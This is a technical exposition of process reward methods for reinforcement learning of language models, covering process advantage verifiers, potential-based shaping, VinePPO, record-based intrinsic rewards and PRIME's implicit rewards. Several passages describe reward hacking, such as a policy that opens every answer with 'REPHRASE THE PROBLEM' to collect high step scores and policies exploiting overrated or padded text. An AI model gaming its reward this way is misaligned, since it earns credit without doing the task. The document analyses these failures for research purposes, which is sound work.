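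## Process advantage verifiers: rewarding the change a step makes

PURE uses the lowest score in a response to assign blame. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead use the change from one score to the next. They reward a step that raises the chance of reaching the right answer and penalize one that lowers it. They measure that chance by how often a second language model, the prover, would finish the solution correctly from that point. When they trained two of Google's Gemma models this way, accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with an outcome reward alone, a much larger gain than Gao and colleagues found with Clip and Delta.

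### Value, Q-value and advantage

Let $h_k$ be the problem and everything written before step $k$, $a_k$ the text of step $k$, and $z$ the outcome reward. For any policy $\mu$ that can continue the text,

$$Q^\mu(h_k,a_k)=\Pr{}_{\mu}(z=1\mid h_k,a_k),\qquad V^\mu(h_k)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[Q^\mu(h_k,a)\right]$$

$$A^\mu(h_k,a_k)=Q^\mu(h_k,a_k)-V^\mu(h_k)$$

The value $V^\mu$ is the chance of success before the step, the Q-value is the chance after it, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the value. Writing a step only appends text, so the value before step $k$ equals the Q-value after step $k-1$. A PRM trained on soft completion labels estimates the Q-values of its completer, so subtracting each score from the next one estimates the completer's advantages. *AutoPSV* (2024) had already used changes in a verifier's confidence to label training data, by looking for the first step where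 confidence drops past a threshold.

Suppose the scores in the running example are Q-values, and that the chance of success before the first step is 0.6.

| Response | Change at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3, 0, −0.7, 0.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.3, 0, −0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 |

The error in B gets a large penalty, and the correct steps before it get none. In the total, every intermediate score cancels, which leaves the last score minus the starting value: $0.3-0.6$ for B and $0.7-0.6$ for C. A hundred more filler steps at 0.7 would leave C's total at 0.1. (Delta subtracts in the opposite direction.)

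C still gets 0.4 more than B for the same wrong answer, because an error in the PRM's learned scores raises the score from 0.3 to 0.7 at the first filler step. A real prover would be no more likely to reach the correct answer after that step, so the step's advantage would be about zero.

### Immediate and summed credit

Setlur and colleagues update the policy $\pi$ with the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\left(Q^\pi(h_k,a_k)+\alpha A^\mu(h_k,a_k)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\right]$$

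The first term comes from the outcome reward, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover's advantage. Through that advantage, step $k$ gets credit only for its own change, not for later ones, because the objective's process term averages over partial solutions written by the previous version of the policy. The gradient of this term therefore ignores a step's influence on the text that follows.

An ordinary implementation of PPO or RLOO would instead treat the advantages as rewards and add them up from step $k$ to the end. The sum would then telescope:

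$$\sum_{j\ge k}A^\mu(h_j,a_j)=z-V^\mu(h_k)$$

No steps remain after the last one, so the final Q-value is the outcome $z$. The term $V^\mu(h_k)$ depends only on the text before step $k$, so it is a baseline and does not affect the expected gradient. Summing the prover's advantages would therefore only add a second copy of the outcome reward. The prover could make the gradient less noisy but could not change its direction. *Rewarding Progress* does not include this calculation, but it matters to anyone reimplementing the method because existing training code sums rewards by default.

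In B, where $z=0$, summed credit gives −0.9 to both the correct second step and the faulty third one, so training has to average over many responses to tell them apart. Immediate credit distinguishes them in a single response, giving them 0 and −0.7. But it also changes what the policy is optimising, because it favours steps that help the prover, including steps that the policy itself cannot follow up.

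### Potential-based shaping

Summed differences have a long history in reinforcement learning, where adding rewards to guide a learner is called shaping. In one well-known failure of shaping, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards its goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of the well-known failures to rewards that are not differences in a potential.

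A potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaping reward for moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

$$F_t=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole response of $T$ moves, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(r_t+F_t\right)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished response has zero potential, the shaped return differs from the original by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy can't affect the starting state $s_0$, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Likewise, at any intermediate state $s$, the Q-value of every possible next step and the value of the state both fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages and the exact policy gradient don't change.

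The proof requires a fixed potential at the end, but $\Phi$ doesn't have to be accurate. B and C both total −0.6 when the final potential is fixed, compared with −0.3 and 0.1 when it isn't.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

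### Any policy's advantages have the same optimum

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a related result, that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ can serve as the process reward without changing which policy is optimal. This follows from the performance difference lemma (2002), which states that the expected sum of $\mu$'s advantages along the responses of a policy $\pi$ equals $\pi$'s expected reward minus $\mu$'s. Since $\mu$ is fixed, maximising this sum also maximises $\pi$'s expected reward.

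Their theorem allows for errors. Suppose a learned reward differs from $A^\mu$ by a root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on some data distribution, and training comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best possible total of the learned reward. With at most $H$ steps per response, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

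The coefficient $C$ measures coverage, meaning how much more often any policy could reach a given state and step than the data does. This is the weak point for language models, because a state is the entire text so far and a policy can reach an enormous number of states that the data hardly covers. Jia and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that the coefficient for whole responses can be exponentially larger than the one for states, and they acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage are equivalent when actions are individual tokens. Even with a modest $C=100$, ten steps and an error of 0.05, the bound is 10, which is too large to constrain a reward between 0 and 1.

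The theorem also concerns where the optimum lies and assumes that training gets close to it. It holds even for a prover $\mu$ that fails from every unfinished solution. That prover's advantages are zero until the last step, where they equal the outcome reward, so the policy gets no extra guidance. Jia and colleagues' claim that any policy can serve as the prover is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' insistence on a careful choice, because the theorem describes the optimum under summed rewards, while *Rewarding Progress* is about how fast a policy learns from immediate ones.

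Jia and colleagues prove that training on Q-values as rewards can lead to a suboptimal policy. *Math-Shepherd* used such rewards.

Their main theorem shows that, with the same coverage, learning from outcome rewards takes no more data than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. They conclude that any observed advantage of process supervision probably reflects the limits of current algorithms. But polynomial factors can be very large in practice, and PAVs are intended to improve those algorithms.

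### Choosing a prover

The most obvious prover is the policy itself. In that case the factor in the update becomes

$$Q^\pi+\alpha A^\pi=(1+\alpha)Q^\pi-\alpha V^\pi$$

The last term is again a baseline, so the exact gradient is the outcome gradient multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate.

A very strong prover is no better, because if it can solve the problem from almost any starting point, its chance of success is equally high after a useful step and a useless one, and the advantages are close to zero. A very weak prover also gives advantages close to zero, because it fails after both steps.

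Setlur and colleagues looked for provers in between, including the best-of-$K$ family. A best-of-$K$ prover finishes the solution $K$ times with the base policy and succeeds if any attempt is right, so its Q-value is $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. The table shows how the prover's chance of success changes after a harmful step on a moderately hard problem and after a helpful step on a very hard one.

| Base policy's chance, before and after | $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
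|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, then 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.42 | −0.03 |
| 0.02, then 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

With $K=32$, the harmful step barely changes the prover's chance of success, because at least one of 32 attempts usually succeeds anyway. The larger $K$ is better on the very hard problem. But when the base policy's chance of success is that small, a moderate $K$ mostly multiplies the policy's own advantages by $K$, so the direction of the exact gradient for that problem hardly changes. The prover's main effect is to give hard problems more weight.

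When Setlur and colleagues used the combined score to guide step-by-step search at test time, best-of-4 worked best of these provers for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They also tried the fine-tuned Gemma models as provers for one another. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than as its own prover.

The same pattern appeared in a toy problem, where a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers and earned a reward only for the whole sequence. With a prover of medium strength, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, while the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Provers outside a fairly narrow range of strength gave almost no signal. These experiments used nearly exact advantages, which are not available in real training runs.

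### The theorem on complementary provers

Setlur and colleagues back this up with a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. With $\alpha=1$ and a small step size $\kappa$, the expected improvement is at least of the order of

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(h,a)\right)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(h,a)\,A^\pi(h,a)\right)\right]$$

The variance is large if the prover clearly distinguishes between the steps the policy might write. The second term is positive if the prover and the policy broadly agree about which steps are good. A complementary prover distinguishes well between steps without disagreeing too much with the policy. The theorem assumes exact values for every possible step, a policy with a separate parameter for each combination of prefix and step instead of a neural network, and an idealised update called the natural policy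 gradient.

The proof in the appendix gives the second term a plus sign in one line and a minus sign in the next, and only the plus fits the explanation. The variance term is a more serious flaw. Suppose a problem has two possible opening steps, and the policy succeeds 1% of the time after either one. The prover succeeds 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other. The prover's advantages vary widely, so the theorem implies a substantial improvement. But shifting probability from one step to the other leaves the policy's success rate at 1%.

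Expanding the update to first order gives an improvement of

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\pi(h,a)\right)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(h,a)\,A^\pi(h,a)\right)\right]$$

with the policy's own variance in place of the prover's. The printed proof reaches the prover's variance because the difference between the new policy and the old one changes sign between two lines. A complementary prover may well help over many updates, since the policy can first learn the better opening and later learn to finish from it. But the theorem does not establish this, and the case for such provers has to rest on the experiments.

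### Training Gemma with process advantage verifiers

A process advantage verifier, or PAV, is a model trained to predict the prover's advantages. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on more than 300,000 partial solutions, estimating the chance of success from each partial solution with 20 completions. The policies were Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained first on MATH solutions and then on correct solutions they had generated. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, and a learned baseline. The weight $\alpha$ was 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger, and most values from 0.5 to 6 gave some improvement.

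The comparison run used the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues call it ORM-RL, but the reward in their formula is an exact check of the answer, which makes it a stronger baseline than the learned outcome models in *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath*. Training with PAVs raised accuracy by 11 points for the smaller policy and 15 for the larger. Both policies finished more than 7 points above ORM-RL, and PAV training was about six times as sample-efficient.

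The policies also solved problems that had previously gone unsolved. For every $N$ up to 128, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among $N$ samples was more than 7 percentage points higher than in the comparison run. Gao and colleagues found almost no change in this rate when they added corrected step scores. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-only policy did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from, which suggests that its responses had become less varied. Immediate credit plausibly explains the difference, because it reinforces a good opening step even when the final answer is wrong.

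The best prover for both policies was the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model. Both policies overtook it within a few updates, and it still helped.

The sixfold saving doesn't count the completions needed to train the verifier. Sampling twenty for each of 300,000 partial solutions takes six million completions. The smaller policy's training run had 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, which is 320,000 responses if the batch size counts responses. The verifier can be reused, but for a single run these completions would far outnumber the responses it saves.

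The weight on the prover's advantage is also high. At $\alpha=5$, the false jump of 0.4 at C's first filler step would earn 2.0, twice the reward for a correct answer. As in *Math-Shepherd*, a 512-token limit left the policy little room to find such errors.

In another test, Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantage with its Q-value. In several runs, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never learned better solutions. The prover can still solve the problem after that line, so the line has a high Q-value even though it makes no progress. With exact values for all possible steps, the two rewards would give the same update, because they differ only by the baseline $V^\mu(h_k)$. Setlur and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to noise, which the baseline reduces.

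### VinePPO's fresh rollouts

Noise is also the reason why the policy's own advantages can be useful in practice, even though they add nothing to the exact gradient. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, kept PPO and its outcome reward but removed the critic. They estimate the value $\hat V$ of a partial solution as soft completion labels do, from the share of $K$ completions that reach the right answer, but the current policy writes the completions. A step's advantage is the change in that value:

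$$\hat A_k=\hat V(h_{k+1})-\hat V(h_k)$$

For the last step, the actual outcome replaces $\hat V(h_{k+1})$. All tokens in a step share its advantage, and the extra completions are used only to estimate values. The method has no learned reward for the policy to exploit, and the gradient is unbiased for any $K$, even 1.

A single estimate from the default nine completions is rough. If the true chance of success is 50%, the estimate's standard error is 0.17, which is larger than the change most steps make. But these errors average out over many responses, whereas a critic's errors may be systematic.

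Kazemnejad and colleagues compared PPO's critic with nearly exact values, which they got by running 256 completions from each step, and found large errors. The critic often rated hopeless positions as promising, and it also rated promising ones as hopeless. When they sampled five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of the training run, even though a standard measure of its fit looked good throughout. The critic also got worse towards the end of a solution, where the text is more varied, while value estimates from completions became more accurate.

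The VinePPO experiments used GSM8K and MATH to train RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Both models were more accurate on both benchmarks when trained with VinePPO than with PPO, GRPO or RLOO, and the lead was larger on MATH. The table compares VinePPO with PPO on the same hardware.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update | up to 5 times as long | up to 2 times as long |
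| Updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time to match PPO's best accuracy | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO, so the comparison does not favour their method. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time and also shortened the total time.

The compute required depends heavily on response length. For a response with ten equal steps, sampling nine completions from the start of each step generates about 50 times as many tokens as the response itself contains. With 100 steps, the factor is about 450. The experiments capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and the approach would require far more compute for models that reason over tens of thousands.

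Setlur and colleagues describe VinePPO as the special case in which the policy is its own prover, and they argue that a separate prover brings much larger gains. Their argument relies on the theorem and the toy problem, which both assume accurate advantages and therefore can't show the benefit of VinePPO, which is to reduce noise in the advantage estimates. They did not compare the two methods on the same model.

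*ProcessThinker* (2026) uses rollouts to score each step in answering questions about videos. A step's score is the share of completions from that step that succeed, so the method rewards the success rate reached rather than the change the step makes. Training Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with GRPO and these scores improved results on four benchmarks. According to the paper, the main limitation is the added inference compute, along with noise and sensitivity to where one step ends and the next begins.

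### When the potential is a learned PRM

Even a PRM that is wrong about every step can serve as a potential without changing which policy is optimal, but only if the algorithm sums the differences in full and gives every finished response the same potential. Many recipes break one of these conditions.

If the last score stays in the total, the policy can earn more by ending on a line that the PRM scores highly. Adding steps no longer raises the reward by itself, because the total can't exceed 1 minus the starting value. With PPO's $\lambda$ below 1, the intermediate scores cancel only partly, as they did under Delta. With immediate credit, as in *Rewarding Progress*, nothing cancels, and each scoring error directly affects the update. Using differences still limits how often the policy can collect false gains, because scores stop at 1 and must eventually fall before they can rise again.

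That limit disappears if a recipe rewards every rise in the score and ignores every fall. A and B would both get 0.4 and C would get 0.8, because the recipe would still reward C's false jump but no longer penalize its error. A policy that alternated between text scored 0.3 and text scored 0.7 would earn another 0.4 each round, much like the cyclist.

### Rewarding only new records

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep the one-sided reward but close this loophole. (An earlier version had the title *Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning*.) Their method needs neither a PRM nor extra completions. After each step it feeds the policy the known correct answer and reads off $\ell_k$, the average log-probability that the policy gives to the answer's tokens. A step earns a reward only if it beats the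 best level so far:

$$m_0=\ell_0,\qquad m_k=\max(m_{k-1},\ell_k),\qquad g_k=m_k-m_{k-1}$$

The rewards sum to the highest level reached minus the starting level, $\max_k \ell_k-\ell_0$. A detour that lowers the level and then restores it earns no reward, and neither does filler that never raises the level above its previous maximum.

However, the rule does not penalise errors. With the example scores and a starting value of 0.6, it gives all three responses 0.3 for the first step and nothing afterwards, since none later scores above 0.9. Only the outcome reward distinguishes A from B and C. An incorrect step can also earn credit if it makes the correct answer more likely, and a longer response has more chances to exceed its previous highest score by luck, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

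They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, normalising the process and outcome rewards separately. The full method also imitates the policy's own correct solutions and, for questions with images, reduces the reward if the answer is just as likely with a blank image. They trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model for each of eight benchmarks, and the full method beat outcome-only GRPO on all eight, by 2.2 to 11.0 points. A second experiment used models of the same size, trained on broader data, to show where the gains come from. The table gives its average accuracy over four text and four image benchmarks.

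| Training signal | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| Record reward | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| Outcome and record rewards | 64.9 | 53.0 |
| Outcome and record rewards, plus imitation | 65.1 | 59.0 |

On text, adding the record reward to the outcome reward gained one point. On images, combining the two rewards without imitation did worse than the outcome reward alone, even with the blank-image check, so the record reward cannot explain the full method's lead on images. Each result comes from a single run.

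The method also does less step-level credit assignment than its title suggests. It adds up the records in a response, compares the total with the totals for the rest of the group, and gives every reasoning token in the response the same advantage. Wang and colleagues tested a variant that divided the same total among the steps, and it averaged 64.4 on text, compared with 64.9 without the division. The likelihood checks lengthened training by only 7%, because finding the probability of a known answer takes much less compute than sampling completions.

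## PRIME: learning step rewards from outcome labels during training

Most methods that train on a learned PRM freeze it first, so the policy can drift away from the kind of text the PRM learned to score. Relabelling steps after every update would be too expensive. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), avoids step labels by training the reward model only on whether final answers are right. It updates the reward model on every batch of responses and derives a reward for each token from that model's probabilities. After 240 training steps, a policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on the outcome reward alone. The method's algebra suggests that better step-level credit may not be the main reason for the gain.

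### A reward from two language models

PRIME takes its reward from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. It needs two language models that start as identical copies. One is the reward model $\pi_\phi$, which will be trained, and the other is a frozen reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

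where $\beta$ is a scale factor, 0.05 in both papers. With $z$ for the outcome reward and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the reward model minimises

$$-\left[z\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))+(1-z)\log\left(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\right)\right]$$

This is the usual loss for classifying responses as correct or incorrect. Minimizing it raises the probability of correct responses relative to the reference model and lowers the probability of incorrect ones.

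A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

$$r_\phi(y)=\sum_{t}r_\phi(y_t),\qquad r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Each term is an implicit process reward. A step's reward is the sum of these terms over its tokens, and nobody has to decide where steps begin and end.

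### What the derivation guarantees

Let $q_t$ be the running total of token rewards up to token $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The expectation runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. The proof is short. Since $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, the expectation equals (leaving out the prompt)

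$$\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_{y_{>t}}\pi_\phi(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})=\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

because the reward model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_t$.

The running total is therefore a kind of Q-value, and each token's reward is the change in it, much like the step advantages of Setlur and colleagues. But the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees only that the reward model's scores for partial responses are consistent with its scores for finished ones. If the scores for finished responses are wrong, the partial scores will reflect the same errors.

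The average also gives high-scoring continuations extra weight. Suppose one continuation in ten would score 0.5 and the other nine −0.5. The ordinary mean is −0.4, but at $\beta=0.05$ the formula gives 0.38. Like a hard completion label, it can score a step highly even if the reference model rarely recovers from it. Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ always lies between the mean and the maximum, and argue that it could therefore be more accurate than either soft or hard labels. However, both bounds are based on the reward model's own scores, and a number between a low estimate and a high one can still be further from the truth than one of them.

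The formula gives $q_0=0$ for an empty response whether the problem is easy or hard, so the running total is a relative score, not the probability of success.

A negative reward doesn't establish that a step is wrong, because the training loss constrains only the total reward for each response. If response B from the running example were in the training data, the model could fit its label by putting the whole penalty on the wrong final answer and none on the error at step 3. Training on many responses that share an opening encourages the model to place the penalty earlier, but the loss doesn't measure where the penalty falls.

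### One training iteration

Cui and colleagues start the policy, the reward model and the reference from the same fine-tuned model. Each iteration then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. A program checks the results. A mathematics answer earns 1 or 0, and a piece of code earns the share of tests it passes.
3. A filter keeps only the prompts on which the policy succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time.
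4. The reward model and the reference compute the reward for every token.
5. The reward model trains on the outcomes of the same responses.
6. The algorithm computes the advantages and updates the policy.

By default, PRIME trains the policy on token rewards computed before the reward model is updated. A response's label therefore affects the process rewards for later responses but not for that response. When Cui and colleagues recomputed the rewards after the update, the reward model distinguished right from wrong responses more accurately, but the policy learned no faster.

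PRIME computes separate advantages for the process and outcome rewards and adds them. For token $t$ of response $i$ in a group of $M$,

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{s=t}^{|y_i|}\gamma^{s-t}\left(r_\phi(y_{i,s})-b_i\right)+\left(z_i-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}z_j\right)$$

$$b_i=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{r_\phi(y_j)}{|y_j|}$$

In the first part of the advantage, $b_i$ is the average reward per token in the other responses. PRIME subtracts $b_i$ from every token's reward, then sums the results from token $t$ to the end, which is sum-form credit. (The published RLOO formula omits the division by length $|y_j|$, but the accompanying text describes averaged rewards and the GRPO version includes the division.) The second part is ordinary RLOO on the outcome reward. Cui and colleagues keep the two parts separate because mixing the raw values could cause numerical instability. The policy update uses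 PPO's clipped loss without a KL penalty.

### An invented example

In this invented example, with $\beta=0.05$ and $\gamma=1$, a response has three steps of ten tokens each and ends in a wrong answer. Two of the other three responses in the group are right, so the outcome part of the advantage is $0-0.67$. The average process reward of those three responses is 0.005 per token, and subtracting it lowers each step's total by 0.05. The last two columns apply to the first token of each step.

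| Step | Log-ratio | Process reward | After centring | Process return | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.45 | −1.12 |
| 2 | −12 | −0.60 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −1.27 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.62 |

With the outcome reward alone, every token would get −0.67. PRIME penalises the suspicious second step most, but it also penalises the first step more than the outcome reward would, because the first step's return includes the drop at the second step.

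The centring makes the total depend on the response's length. Suppose the response ended with another forty filler tokens, to which both models gave the same probabilities. The filler's process reward would be zero, but subtracting the average of 0.005 per token would lower the total by 0.2. In a group of mostly wrong responses, the average might be −0.005, and the same filler would raise the total by 0.2. Cheng and colleagues rejected a similar baseline for PURE after their policy learned to write single-step solutions. In PRIME, the bias depends on the number of tokens, so removing step breaks doesn't increase the reward.

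### Accuracy and training time

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked responses from a larger Llama model and then applied reinforcement learning, drawing on 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 coding problems. They tested the results on five sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems. The table shows average accuracy after 240 steps with each of four algorithms.

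| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

PRIME improved all four averages, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. With RLOO, it was ahead on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on AIME 2024. The headline improvement of 15.1 points is over the fine-tuned model, after 592 training steps. After 240 steps, PRIME had gained 12.2 points over that model, and training with the outcome reward alone had gained 8.1.

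The size of PRIME's lead depends on the checkpoint. Its average was 36.5% at step 160 and rose 4.5 points over the next 80 steps. But PRIME still led by 3.7% after 800 steps, and by about 4.4% when both methods sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of four.

PRIME needed 40% as many steps as outcome-only RLOO to reach the same training reward. Each step took about 28% longer according to the published timings (the paper's text gives 24%), so PRIME reached that reward in roughly half the time. On RhoMath 1.1B, PRIME finished 96 steps in 1.22 hours, while VinePPO took 13.94 hours. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 18.8% with PRIME and 18.4% with VinePPO, a difference of two problems.

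### Frozen and updated reward models

To test whether updating matters, Cui and colleagues trained a separate reward model, EurusPRM, on about 500,000 additional responses from Llama and Qwen models. They ran PRIME once with EurusPRM frozen and once with it updated during training. The frozen model was good at distinguishing the policy's right responses from its wrong ones at first, but got steadily worse as the policy changed. The updated model became more accurate during training, and the policy trained with it also performed better.

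Starting the reward model as a plain copy of the fine-tuned policy worked better still, even though that copy had not been trained on the extra data. Cui and colleagues suggest that this model suits the policy better because it learns only from the policy's own responses. Another possible reason is that a copy of the reference gives every token a reward of exactly zero at first. The process reward grows only as the reward model learns, so early training avoids large rewards from a model poorly matched to the policy.

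A bigger reward model didn't help. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.

### Reward or value function?

The running total $q_t$ can also serve as a baseline, in place of PPO's critic. Cui and colleagues compared the two uses with REINFORCE, at $\gamma=1$ and without a group baseline:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{value}}=z-q_{t-1},\qquad \hat A_t^{\text{reward}}=z+\sum_{s\ge t}r_\phi(y_s)$$

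Using the PRM as a reward model clearly worked better in training than using it as a value model. On the benchmarks, the reward version averaged 37.8% and the value version 36.6%, compared with 36.0% for plain REINFORCE and 35.8% for PPO with an ordinary critic. "Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" concludes that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models.

The two formulas are more alike than they look. The rewards from token $t$ onward add up to the whole response's score minus the running total before $t$, so

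$$\hat A_t^{\text{reward}}=z+r_\phi(y)-q_{t-1}=\hat A_t^{\text{value}}+r_\phi(y)$$

The reward version is the value version plus the learned score for the whole response. Because $q_{t-1}$ acts as a baseline, it doesn't affect the expected gradient. Splitting the reward across tokens therefore gives the same expected gradient as putting a single learned outcome reward on the last token, and can change only the noise in the gradient estimate.

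*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, groups PRIME with methods that reduce variance through step-level advantages. That description fits the value version, which gained only 0.6 points over plain REINFORCE. Adding $r_\phi(y)$ gained another 1.2 points. These are small differences between single runs, and the value version may be weaker than it could be because $q_{t-1}$ is a poorly scaled predictor of $z$. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that finer credit assignment is the main benefit. Cui and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would put $r_\phi(y)$ on the last token as a single reward.

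The same algebra complicates the description of PRIME as potential-based shaping, because the potential of a finished response equals its learned score $r_\phi(y)$ rather than a fixed value. The policy can therefore increase its total reward by writing responses that the reward model overrates.

The benefit from a learned outcome score is surprising, since Gao and colleagues gained nothing by adding an ORM to an exact check. However, their ORM was frozen, and its highest score earned a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

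### Why updates may limit reward hacking

Suppose the reward model scores a phrase too highly and the policy starts using it in wrong answers. The answer check labels those responses 0, and the next update lowers the probability the reward model gives the phrase in such contexts. A frozen PRM would keep rewarding it. This correction works only if the reward model learns at least as fast as the policy finds new exploits. In the main experiments, the reward model's learning rate was twice the policy's.

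Cui and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that online updating fundamentally mitigates reward hacking, because the answer check can only expose exploits that lead to wrong answers. If a response reaches the right answer by a lucky guess or pads a sound solution with repetition, its label is 1, and the update makes the reward model favour such text. Responses that answered correctly but never stopped, which eventually ruined one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, would pass the answer check. Reward-model accuracy is also measured on whole responses, so it doesn't show where the low token rewards fall.

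### Do outcome labels contain enough information about steps?

The strongest objection to PRIME is that its process rewards come from the same labels as its outcome reward. A human annotator can notice a wrong step in a solution with a right answer, but PRIME uses no such independent judgement.

Tests of error-finding support this. *FreePRM* (2025) reports that EurusPRM scores 31.3 on ProcessBench, far below the 57.5 that Cheng and colleagues' PRM reached with human labels. EurusPRM was trained on fixed data, so a reward model that PRIME keeps updating might do better on its own policy's responses. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues show the same weakness in an ordinary ORM, whose scores for intermediate steps fluctuated and matched the steps' correctness poorly.

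The outcome labels are not the only cause, however. FreePRM also learns without step labels, and according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), it derives provisional ones from whether the final answer was right. It scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, so outcome labels can evidently support much better error-finding than implicit rewards achieve.

Implicit rewards worked in reranking even though they were poor at finding errors. Yuan and colleagues tested them on MATH-500 using candidate answers from three models. Their best version chose a right answer 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, which took far more compute to build because of its completion labels. Training the implicit reward model further on those step labels did not help. A Llama model with no reward training, ranking responses by its own probabilities, reached 45.8%,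 compared with 39.1% for a single sample, so more than half of the improvement over a single sample did not require reward training.

PRIME's reward model can speed up learning without adding new information. An outcome advantage uses the labels of four responses to one prompt, while the reward model learns from the labels of thousands of responses to many prompts. If a type of algebraic slip has led to wrong answers in earlier batches, the reward model can penalise it when it appears again. It can also score two wrong responses to the same prompt differently, although their outcome rewards are the same. These are reasons to expect faster learning even if the token rewards don't reliably identify individual errors, and Cui and colleagues did observe faster learning.

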